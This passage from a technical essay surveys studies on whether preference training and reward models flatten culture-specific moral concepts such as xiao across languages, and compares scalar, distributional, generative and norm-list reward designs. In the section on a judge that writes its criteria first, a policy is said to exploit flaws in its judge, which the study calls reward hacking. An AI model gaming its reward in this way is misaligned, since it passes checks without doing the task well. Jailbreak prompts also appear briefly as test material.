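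The measure counts equal scores as success, but a person who asks in Mandarin usually wants a reply in Mandarin. CARB also instructs generative judges to check the language of the answers, so a reward model that gives a lower score to an Arabic reply to a Mandarin question is doing what those judges were told to do.

Equal scores are also ambiguous when translation loses meaning. Suppose a Mandarin answer tells the user with the ailing parent what *xiào* requires, and the English version calls it "filial duty", which leaves out part of what the word means. If the two versions score the same, the reward model may have treated the English phrase as carrying the full meaning of *xiào*, as a well-informed reader would. Or it may have treated *xiào* as meaning no more than the English phrase, which is the flattening Hsieh and Lian fear. A lower score for the English version is just as hard to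 interpret, since it could reflect a bias against English or a correct response to an answer that conveys less.

Even with a perfect translation, the right ranking may depend on the language, as it did in the example where different camps judged the Mandarin and the English prompts. Here is how three imaginary reward models would do on the three kinds of test, if judges were divided in that way over some of the items:

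| Reward model | Translated pairs with English labels | Equal scores across languages | Questions with local answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies English speakers' verdicts in every language | High accuracy | Passes | Fails where local verdicts differ |
| Does the same, but adds 2 points to every Hindi answer | High accuracy | Fails | Fails where local verdicts differ |
| Follows local judges in each language | Lower accuracy | Fails | High accuracy |

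The first reward model passes two of the three tests even though it erases local judgements, while the last keeps them and passes only one. For a question about a drain plug or a sum, the verdict should be the same in every language, and any difference is a mistake. For the question about the ailing parent, giving the same verdict in every language may be the mistake.

Subtracting each language's average score would distinguish the second reward model from the third, because it would remove the bonus for Hindi but leave the differences in ranking. It wouldn't show whether those differences came from local values or from misreading, and no comparison between a reward model's own scores can. The test suggested earlier, in which people who hold the concept of *xiào* rank several good answers, could show this if English speakers also ranked careful translations of those answers. Researchers could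 then check whether the reward model's rankings differ between the two languages for the same answers as people's rankings do.

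## Do trained models express the same values in every language?

If a common score flattened moral differences, the language models trained on it should express similar values in every language. Anyone can test this without access to a company's reward model by comparing what a finished chatbot writes in Hindi and in English. The survey behind the Community Alignment dataset found that 21 models expressed much the same values as one another in English, but each of them might still express different values in Hindi.

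### Claude in 20 languages

The largest of these comparisons is *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 about its own models. It covers 309,815 conversations on subjective matters, such as whether to take a new job. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each of three models in each of the 20 languages people use most with Claude.

An earlier Anthropic study had identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. The researchers merged these by hand into 339 broader ones, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in every conversation. They then looked for values that tend to appear together and reduced the labels to four axes.

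| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the other end | Where Claude leaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
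| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Claude was more polite and playful in Hindi and Arabic, and affirmed people's ideas more often, while in English and Russian it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may get different impressions of how good it is.

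Most of these differences are in the manner of the reply, however. The user with the ailing parent could get the same advice, to go home, from a warm reply or a rigorous one. The first axis is probably the closest to morality, since it includes harm reduction, and it was one of the two that varied least between languages.

Anthropic did not test whether the differences follow the values of each language's speakers, and says it doesn't know what causes them. One possibility is that training for consistent values works better in languages with more data. Another is that the text available in some languages contains more professional writing, which may express different values. The company is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable, because languages have different conversational norms.

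The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes any differences that arise because the model mirrors its users' values. For example, if Mandarin speakers mention duty to their parents more often and Claude therefore does too, the controlled results will leave out that difference.

The result also depends on Claude applying its labels the same way in every language, which it may not do. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that language-model judges scored the same content higher in Hindi than in Italian. Claude might, for example, label an ordinary courtesy in Hindi as warm but not its English equivalent.

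### From 339 values to four numbers

Anthropic's method also shows how compression can hide a moral concept. It reduces 339 yes-or-no labels to four numbers per conversation, and a reward model compresses further, to one number per answer. The four axes capture 15% of the variation in the labels. If the labels were unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would capture only about 1.2% (4/339), so these axes reflect a real pattern. But they leave out the other 85%, so two replies with the same four numbers can express quite different values.

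Rare values are the most likely to disappear. If a value appears in a share p of conversations, its label has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a value in half of all conversations and about 0.001 for a value in one conversation in a thousand. Methods of this kind usually look for the directions in which data vary most, so the common value counts about 250 times as much as the rare one unless someone rescales the labels. Rescaling helps only a little if the rare value seldom appears alongside others, because each axis summarises values that rise and fall together. On each of Anthropic's axes, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than average.

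Some of the loss happens before anyone computes an axis. The list of values is in English, so a Mandarin reply that reasons from *xiào* has to go under the closest English headings. The same would happen with the six moral foundations.

All of this is acceptable in a tool for tracking broad shifts. The axes match what users and Anthropic's staff had noticed about the models, such as Opus 4.7 hedging more than others. The researchers can also go back to the 339 labels when four numbers are too few, but a policy in training can't, because it receives only the score.

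### The moral of the story

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) gave models a more plainly moral task, which was to state the lesson of a story. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, into all 14 languages. Three people from the matching country wrote a moral for each version, which gave 588 human morals. Seven language models also wrote morals, after being told to answer as a native speaker from that country would. Wu and Piper then used encoder networks to measure how similar in meaning any two morals were.

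Nearly all the models wrote morals that were more alike across languages than the human ones. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. Two small models varied more than people did, but probably because the morals they wrote were poor. Wu and Piper also prompted the two strongest models in each target language. Gemini's morals then varied more between languages and GPT-4o's varied less, but both still varied much less than the human ones.

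This looks like the predicted flattening, but the human results make it hard to interpret. Morals written by people who read a story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Most of the human variation was therefore between individuals. One model's 14 answers would probably be more alike than those of 14 people, even if the model reproduced every cultural difference among them. A fairer test would compare how much the morals a model writes vary between languages with how much they vary when it answers repeatedly in one language.

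The study also doesn't show that the remaining variation in the models' morals followed readers' values. GPT-4o and Gemini came closer to a typical reader's moral than another reader with the same language did, but Wu and Piper suggest that these models write something near the average of many human morals. For a Korean novel, one Dutch reader wrote "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o's morals in Hungarian and Japanese were both about love and self-sacrifice.

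In a survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, people slightly preferred morals from their own culture to morals from elsewhere, but they preferred GPT-4o's more average morals to either. If annotators respond to chatbot answers in the same way, their honest choices will train a reward model to favour widely shared lessons over local ones. A local concept could then fall into disuse even if annotators never misrank an answer.

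The models' morals also fitted a standard list of ten human values better than the human morals did. GPT-4o, used as the labeller, found no value from the list in 36% of the human morals and in under 3% of the models'. With Gemini as the labeller, the figures fell to 4.8% and 0.1%. Values that were common in the human morals, such as security and benevolence, were even more common in the models', and rarer ones, such as power and hedonism, were even rarer.

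### Verdicts on the same dilemmas

A model can change its verdicts from one language to another without moving closer to anyone's values. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas in six languages to open models (13 in the paper's latest version). One of their datasets, UniMoral, contains verdicts from native speakers of each language, so the models don't have to be judged against English speakers alone. If the models had adopted each community's outlook, they should have agreed with its speakers about equally well in every language, but their agreement varied widely from one language to another.

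| Language | Match with native speakers' verdicts (weighted F1, where 1 is perfect) |
| --- | --- |
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The figure for Hindi is very low. If the correct verdicts split evenly between two options, random guessing would score about 0.5, and always giving the same verdict would score 0.33. So the Hindi result seems to reflect trouble with the task more than a distinctive set of values. The models did no better at following local verdicts on a Chinese dataset that the researchers translated into the other five languages. They scored highest in Russian, followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish.

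Farid and colleagues also used a language model to classify the ethical theory behind each explanation that another model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its verdicts. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an action by its consequences, was the most common kind in five of the six languages. In Hindi, reasoning from duties was more common, which the researchers consider broadly consistent with earlier work on South Asian morality. The explanations in Chinese did not clearly emphasize harmony or the group, although earlier research might suggest they would.

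They also tested more directly whether native speakers' scores on the revised moral foundations questionnaire predicted the models' choices in UniMoral. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the foundations predicted the choices, and concern for care didn't predict them in any language. So the variation did not follow speakers' values, except possibly in the Hindi explanations.

Local training text may not be enough to change this. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of another model, OLMo 2, for phrases that also appeared in its replies. About 89% of the matching web pages for Chinese replies were in Chinese, and most came from the Chinese-speaking world. This search can identify texts that resemble a reply, but not which ones caused the verdict. The mostly utilitarian explanations came from Qwen, not OLMo 2, so nobody has shown that the same model combined local sources with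 imported reasoning.

### Naming the country

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested whether Claude's advice changes when users say where they live. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out the principles it trains Claude to follow. He chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree most and put them to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than those in Anthropic's study. He also rewrote each question as a request for advice. For instance, a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a father whose son had just come out as gay.

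Claude's direct answers were most like the national averages of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, while the United States ranked 14th. On 31 of 47 questions, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the 90 national averages in the comparison. The same would often be true of any person with firm opinions, because a country can average 10 on a scale from 1 to 10 only if everyone there picks 10.

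Pourdavood then added a sentence to the requests for advice to say that the user was writing from one of 12 countries. The average change in Claude's position was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it wasn't statistically significant for any country. In three-quarters of the cases he could compare with survey data, the position didn't change. When it did, it moved towards the country's values 60% of the time. Claude left the matter to the user's values or culture in only 3.5% of replies.

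This is good evidence that a brief mention of a country hardly changes Claude's advice, but every request was in English. A request written in Arabic from Cairo gives the model a different signal from an English request that mentions Egypt. A longer description of local norms might also have changed the advice more. Pourdavood suspects that the constitution reinforces a Western lean in the training text, but acknowledges that his experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

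Models seem to have a default set of values. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models with survey data from 90 societies. When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, which ranked second for the fourth model. These default answers weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey responses. When they were compared with the survey data, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness.

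### When names pass for values

Some variation between languages is easy to mistake for a difference in values. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu et al., August 2026) audited 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. Many of the outputs were short stories and news items about people in 18 occupations. A language model extracted culturally specific details, such as Thanksgiving, croissants or a character called Grandma Li, and rated how relevant each was to the three cultures. On average, the details scored highest for the culture associated with the language of the story.

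They then trained a classifier to guess which language each detail came from. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original wording, 72.1% after translation into English, and 55.8% after they also masked names. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so translation and masking together removed about two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

Some of the lost two-thirds was substantive. Translation can remove meaning along with wording, as when *xiào* becomes "filial duty", and the name of a festival may matter to a story. But the audit shows that a model can look culturally grounded by changing the names. A reply that moves the ailing parent to Chengdu and calls her Grandma Li could still give the same advice as the English version.

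Feng and colleagues found such details in only 6.6% of the stories and news items, though they didn't measure how many their method missed. Values were one of ten kinds of detail they looked for, alongside food, places and institutions. Their controls would be useful in a study of moral advice, where judges could compare translated replies with the names removed.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

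To connect any of this to reward models, researchers have to compare a model before and after the training stage that uses one. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, made this comparison for the countries that models mention. They wrote 1,320 questions such as "What values shape family life?", translated them into 24 languages, and told eight finished models to choose a place and answer briefly. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of answers were about a country where the question's language is official. Among the rest, Japan and the United States came up most often.

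The comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions were only in English. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, post-training spread mentions less evenly across countries and concentrated them more on the United States and Japan. Many models named more countries after post-training, but most of their mentions were still of a few countries.

OLMo's developers also released versions of the model from intermediate stages of training. Most of the change appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and later training altered it only slightly. Reward models are usually used after that stage, so this is evidence that they didn't cause the fixation on Japan. However, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted which countries the models picked, and a model could give the same advice about family life whichever country it picked.

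*Location Not Found* (2026) also compared base and instruction-tuned models, but on multilingual questions, and it suggests why tuning might have mixed effects. It describes base models as "local simulators" that commit to one local answer, and tuned models as "global observers" that try to offer a diverse range. That range is still selective, as larger models defaulted to American answers more often than smaller ones, both before and after tuning.

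Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured opinions instead of countries. She used Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B whose developers had released a version from each stage. Every version had to predict how particular respondents in 12 countries had answered six questions from the World Values Survey, based on a short description of each person's background and values. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the spread of the predicted answers by the spread of the real ones:

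σ_r = σ_predicted / σ_human

A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as people's answers do, and 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone.

| Stage | All countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
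| After training on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread, and people outside the West lost the most. Preference training, the stage that uses a single score (implicit here), restored a little of it. This fits the earlier finding in *Value Drifts* that training on standard preference datasets barely changes the values a model learned in fine-tuning.

The models were imitating other people, in English, which isn't quite what a chatbot does. Some of the base model's wide spread may be noise, so it isn't a sign of understanding. More spread also isn't always what people want from advice. When the survey asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-4o predicted "never" for every respondent. That is a good answer for a chatbot to give but a poor prediction of the survey, in which the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from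 1 to 10.

The result still doesn't rule out the reward model as a cause of narrowing. Preference training started from a model that had already lost half its spread, and the drift penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The same training might have narrowed a more varied model. Supervised examples also often come from other chatbots, so supervised training could pass on preferences from an earlier reward model.

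The cross-language studies of moral content tested finished models, so none of them can separate the effects of pretraining text, example answers, the constitution and the reward model. A difference between Claude in Hindi and Claude in English could come from any of these or from several together. To isolate the reward model, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on the same examples and prompts, change only the judgements used to train the reward model, and compare the copies in several languages.

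### How a concept can vanish while languages stay different

Even a perfect experiment of this kind could mislead if it looked only for differences between languages, because a common score doesn't have to make languages alike. The formula for the ideal policy shows why. For two answers y₁ and y₂ in a given language, the odds after training are

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

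If the reward model scores the answers identically in Mandarin and English, the last factor is the same in both, so training multiplies the odds in each language by the same amount and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

Suppose that before training, half of a model's Mandarin replies about the ailing parent reason from *xiào*, against 10% of its English ones, and the rest recommend a counsellor. Suppose also that 75% of the Mandarin replies are warm in tone, against 50% of the English ones. The reward model ignores tone and scores *xiào* answers half a point lower in both languages. With β at 0.1, training has this effect:

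| | Mandarin before | Mandarin after | English before | English after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm in tone | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Reasons from *xiào* | 50% | 0.7% | 10% | 0.07% |

The model is still about nine times as likely to reason from *xiào* in Mandarin as in English, and its tone differs between the two languages as much as before. A study of its manner would find healthy variation between languages, but a Mandarin speaker would almost never see the model use *xiào*.

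Uniform answers across languages are also a poor test of whether a model reflects its users' values. Approval of helping relatives seems to be close to universal, so a model that praised it in every language would reflect its users accurately. Differences between languages can be errors, as the verdicts in Hindi probably were.

Researchers could look for erasure directly by following one concept within one language. For example, they could count how often a model uses *xiào* in Mandarin before and after each stage of training, and have people who hold the concept check whether the model uses it correctly. If the count fell, they could ask the model to advise the user on the basis of *xiào*. A good answer would suggest that the model can still use the concept but does so less often, while a bad answer would suggest that it has forgotten the concept, provided it could write a good answer before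 training.

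## Do other kinds of reward keep more?

Developers can try to protect a moral concept by changing what a reward model learns from, or by replacing the single score with another kind of reward. Comparing the two approaches helps show why the concept is lost. Better data should improve an ordinary scalar reward model a lot if the data cause the loss, but only a little if the single score does. The studies so far are about cultural norms in general, many of them points of etiquette, so they are indirect evidence about concepts like *xiào*.

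### Better data, same kind of score

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) kept the Bradley–Terry loss and the single score but changed the comparisons. They took about 1,600 norms from existing cultural benchmarks and had language models write scenarios based on them without stating them. In one, colleagues in Germany give a farewell present to someone, who has to decide whether to open it in front of them (the norm is to open it). Other models removed scenarios that gave the norm away or contained too few clues. About 4,200 remained, covering 19 cultures.

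Ten language models then answered the scenarios, and the researchers also had models write answers at set levels of quality to widen the range. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the hidden norm, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and pairs with different ratings became comparisons. The new data therefore changed both the candidate answers and the judge. The reward model also receives the name of the culture, so its verdict can vary by culture.

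Yuan and colleagues trained several policies with this reward model and compared it with Skywork, a general scalar reward model of the same size. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen3-4B. CultureForest tests open-ended advice in situations where local norms matter, CulShield consists of yes-or-no questions about cultures, and NormCompass is the researchers' own test of advice, graded from 1 to 5.

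| Reward used in training | CultureForest | CulShield | NormCompass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original policy) | 56.18 | 73.07 | 3.27 |
| Skywork (general data) | 23.96 | 76.66 | 3.52 |
| CRISP (cultural scenarios) | 57.60 | 80.19 | 3.69 |

Training on Skywork more than halved the CultureForest score, while the knowledge score rose. This pattern fits disuse, in which the policy can still answer a direct question about a norm but no longer acts on a norm it has to notice for itself. Forgetting should have lowered both scores. With CRISP both scores rose, even though its reward is also a single number.

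Another experiment suggests how a general reward model might cause such a fall. For 71 scenarios, the researchers compared three equally fluent answers: one that follows the norm, one that leaves out the decisive action, and one that politely recommends the opposite. General reward models were good at ranking the first answer above the second, but considerably less reliable at ranking it above the third. In the German scenario, they favoured the answer that recommended thanking everyone warmly and opening the present later in private.

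### Doubts about the fall

Missing cultural data can't be the whole explanation. Yuan and colleagues also tried a reward modeled on an earlier method, CuSiR, in which a language model scores each answer for cultural fit, social fit and politeness. The judge of cultural fit had access to the hidden norm, yet the CultureForest score fell to 24.52, almost the same drop as with Skywork. Because the two rewards are so different, the similar drops may have a shared cause that has little to do with culture.

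The Skywork score is still only 24.29 when unreadable outputs are left out, so broken formatting isn't that cause. The cause might be the length or focus of the readable answers. CultureForest checks each answer against three norms and NormCompass against one, so a policy that learned to give shorter or narrower advice could do well on NormCompass and badly on CultureForest. That would fit the Skywork results, where the NormCompass score rose. Reporting the length of the answers would help to settle this, as would counting separately the norms they followed, ignored and broke, since ignoring a norm is disuse but breaking it is something worse.

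The size of the fall also depends on how hard the policy trains on the reward model's score. When Skywork was used only to choose among 16 answers from other models, its picks averaged 55.4 on CultureForest, compared with 56.9 for random picks. A slight tendency to choose worse answers can evidently accompany a very large fall after 880 training steps.

CRISP's gains also need caution because GPT-5.6 Sol both rated the training answers and graded NormCompass, so the reward model may partly have learned that grader's biases. Two people rated 100 answers and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as with each other (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.71). But like GPT-5.6 Sol, they were shown the norm, so their agreement doesn't show that people from the culture would endorse the norm or the verdict. On CultureForest, which has a different grader, the gain from CRISP was 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B,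 almost nothing for Qwen3-8B, and 11.9 points for a weaker policy.

Suppose the list of norms for China included one that adult children should care for a sick parent in person. The answer based on *xiào* would probably get a 5, the counsellor answer a 3 for being too generic, and the autonomy answer a 1 or 2. The concept would survive, but a Chinese user who puts autonomy first would get the same advice. Two answers that recommend going home might both get a 5, even if one presents *xiào* as obedience and the other allows for gentle objection.

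### A judge that writes its criteria first

Think-as-Locals, from Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark of cultural awareness, changes the form of the reward. It trains a generative judge to write criteria, weight them, compare two answers against them, and only then name a winner. During training the judge earns +1 for the right winner and −1 for the wrong one. It also earns a reward for useful criteria, which is roughly

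log P(right verdict | criteria) − log P(right verdict)

averaged over the words of the verdict. This is positive if writing the criteria made the right verdict more likely.

The researchers also retrained RM-R1, an existing judge that reasons before its verdict, on their own data. These are the average CARB scores for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese:

| Judge | CARB |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with no training as a judge | 62.6 |
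| RM-R1 (7B), as released | 54.6 |
| RM-R1 (7B), retrained on the new data | 75.5 |
| Think-as-Locals (7B) | 78.8 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the new data. The data raised RM-R1's score by 20.9 points, and the new method scored only 3.3 points higher than that. The data would still account for about four-fifths of the gain if it were measured from the untrained Qwen model, which scored higher than the released RM-R1.

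Some of that work may be specific to the benchmark. Of roughly 34,700 training comparisons, 15,459 came from the process that produced CARB. A judge trained on them could learn what CARB's wrong answers usually look like, for example that they often describe another culture.

The study did not include a scalar reward model trained on the same comparisons. Its best scalar model scored 72.6, but that model had 27 billion parameters and different training data. If a 7-billion-parameter scalar model trained on the new data also reached about 75, writing out criteria would add little, but if it stayed near 60, the form of the reward would matter a great deal.

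The criteria can be generic. In a published example, the judge decides whether guests in China usually arrive on time or slightly late. It gives 60% of the weight to accuracy, 30% to relevance and 10% to completeness, and correctly picks punctuality. None of these criteria is specific to China, so the cultural knowledge must have come from what the model had already learned when it applied "accuracy". That works for a factual question. For the user with an ailing parent, the judge would have to write criteria like "respects the duty to the parent" and "respects the user's own plans", and the weights it chose would largely decide the winner, though a developer could at least read those weights and object to them.

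Written verdicts also don't guarantee stable training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with the untrained Qwen model as its judge, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then declined. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploited flaws in the judge. But exploiting the judge should raise the reward, so the training may instead have become unstable.

### A spread of scores

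A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible values. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary reward models rank answers by their Borda count, designed two versions. One gives each answer an average value μ and a spread σ, and predicts that answer a beats answer b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values. A wide spread should indicate that the answer's value depends on something the reward model can't see, such as who is judging.

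They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In the first version, differences between the answers' average values explained 89% of the variation in value when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 77% when it was trained on harmlessness alone, and 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure for the mixture shows that the model detected the hidden disagreement.

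A developer can then choose answers cautiously by comparing values near the bottom of each range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The second distributional version did so 32% of the time when it compared averages and 13% when it compared the lowest 1% of values. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

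Caution of this kind has a different effect on moral disagreement. Recall the population in which 40% put duty first, 40% put autonomy first, and everyone else prefers the counsellor answer. Suppose each judge gives 10 points to their first choice, 6 to their second and 0 to their third. A perfect distributional model would then offer the developer these scores:

| Score used | Duty | Counsellor | Autonomy |
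| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 4.6 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 75th percentile | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The cautious rule favours the counsellor answer even more than the average does. A rule based on the 75th percentile favours the two answers that people feel strongly about, but it would also reward any other answer that a quarter of judges love and the rest hate. The distribution shows that judges disagree, but someone still has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

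A real model might not learn these spreads. In this population the comparisons split 60–40, 60–40 and 50–50. The formula fits those splits perfectly if all three answers have the same spread, but also if duty and autonomy have wide spreads and the counsellor answer has a narrow one. The model would have to learn the difference in spread from other answers and prompts.

The formula also treats the two values as independent, as if different people had supplied them. If two versions of the duty answer both have wide spreads and one is slightly improved, the formula predicts nearly even odds between them, even when every judge prefers the improved version. Training on many such pairs would tend to shrink the spreads and hide the division.

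### Several scores, or a list of norms

A reward model can also have several heads, which are separate final layers on the same network that each produce a score. One head might score respect for family duty and another respect for the user's independence. This keeps the two values separate, whereas a single score would blend them. But training a policy requires one number per answer, so developers usually combine the scores in a weighted sum.

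Suppose the duty answer scores 5 for duty and 1 for independence, the autonomy answer scores 1 for duty and 5 for independence, and the counsellor answer scores 3.5 for both. If duty has weight w and independence has weight 1 − w, the duty answer has the highest weighted score when w is above 0.625, the autonomy answer when w is below 0.375, and the counsellor answer when w is in between. The choice of weight therefore determines which answer is preferred. A developer could let users set the weight, which would help those who know what they want and are willing to say so.

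Someone also has to choose what each head scores. The CuSiR-style reward had three scores, each produced by a separate prompt to a language model, and none was about obligations to parents.

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a written list of norms for each country. It selected 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ and turned each country's most common answer into a norm. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the policy's replies with the relevant norms for the country. A reply earned +1 if it supported at least one norm, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive.

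They trained a small Qwen model for nine countries at once. Its answers matched the survey's results with an average score of 82.8 out of 100, compared with 72.5 before training and 79.5 after fine-tuning on example answers. This test somewhat favors the norm-based training, because the norms came from the same survey. On a separate test of detecting offensive or biased language, the norm-based training did better than the fine-tuning in six of nine countries.

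Like CRISP's reward, this one could count against the counsellor answer, since evasive replies get no reward. If the Chinese list included a norm of caring for parents, the duty answer would get +1 and the autonomy answer −1. The autonomy answer would get −1 even if 45% of people in the country agreed with it, because only the most common view becomes a norm. If no norm on the list covered the question, the duty answer would get no reward either.

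### Balancing a community against the majority

Another approach gives each community its own reward model but limits how far that model can move from a general one. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, start from a "global" reward model and adapt it to one country's judgements in two steps. The first step is a filter. It discards comparisons where the global model already agrees with the country's judge, since those have little to teach. The second step multiplies the loss on each remaining comparison by

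W = min(exp((r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β), 1)

where r is the global model's score, y_w is the answer the judge preferred, y_l is the rejected answer, and β sets how sharply the weight falls. The more strongly the global model disagrees with the judge, the less the comparison counts.

They tested the method on English conversations from seven countries in the PRISM dataset. The table shows how often different versions of one small reward model predicted the judges' choices, averaged over the countries. The last column covers only the comparisons that the original global model got wrong.

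| Training | All comparisons | Comparisons the global model got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global model, unchanged | 58.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| All of the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Oh and colleagues prefer the tuned version, which did best overall. Someone trying to preserve a local moral concept might well prefer the untuned one, which scored 0.7 points lower overall but predicted many more of the distinctive choices. The overall gains are small. With a larger reward model, the best version beat ordinary training on the country's data by only 0.15 points.

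The weights are the riskiest part for a concept like *xiào*. Suppose β is 1 and a judge prefers the duty answer to the counsellor answer. The judgement keeps two-thirds of its weight if the global model scores the counsellor answer 0.4 points higher, but only 5% if the gap is 3 points. So the people who hold *xiào* would have the least influence where the global model underrates it most.

There is a good reason for the weights, though. One of the most extreme disagreements in PRISM involved a reply about cheesecake that was preferred even though it ended in stray computer code, which probably reflects a careless rating. Careless ratings and deep moral differences both appear as large gaps, so the formula can't separate them. Oh and colleagues themselves warn that disagreement with a global model is not the same as authentic cultural value, and that treating a country as one group can hide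 its minorities.

This method keeps the Bradley–Terry model and the single score but changes which judgements count and how much. It therefore belongs with the changes to data as much as with the changes to form.

### Data against form

The *CRISP* experiments come closest to a direct comparison. Yuan and colleagues had several reward models each pick the best of 16 answers. They tested scalar models as well as QRM, a distributional reward model, and ArmoRM, which scores several objectives.

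| Reward model | Form | Training data | NormCompass | CultureForest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | – | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| Skywork, 4B | Scalar | General | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| CRISP, 4B | Scalar | Cultural scenarios | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Skywork, 27B | Scalar | General | 3.79 | 56.0 |
| QRM, 27B | Distributional | General | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | Several objectives | General | 3.75 | 54.5 |

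The two 27-billion-parameter models scored almost the same despite differing in form, while the two 4-billion-parameter models, which share a form but differ in data, scored nearly 5 points apart on CultureForest. No general reward model of any form beat random choice on CultureForest. These results favour the data view. However, the test requires picking one answer, which reduces every reward model's output to a single ranking, so a distributional model gets no credit for representing disagreement between people.

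A proper experiment would start from one base model and train a scalar, a distributional and a generative reward model on the same two sets of comparisons, one general and one from people who hold the concept in question. If the scalar model kept *xiào* as well as the others once it had the second set, the form of the reward model would matter little. The most informative cases would be those where people who hold *xiào* disagree about what it requires. A single score can't show that disagreement, even with more judgements of the same kind, so another form has the best chance of doing better in these cases.
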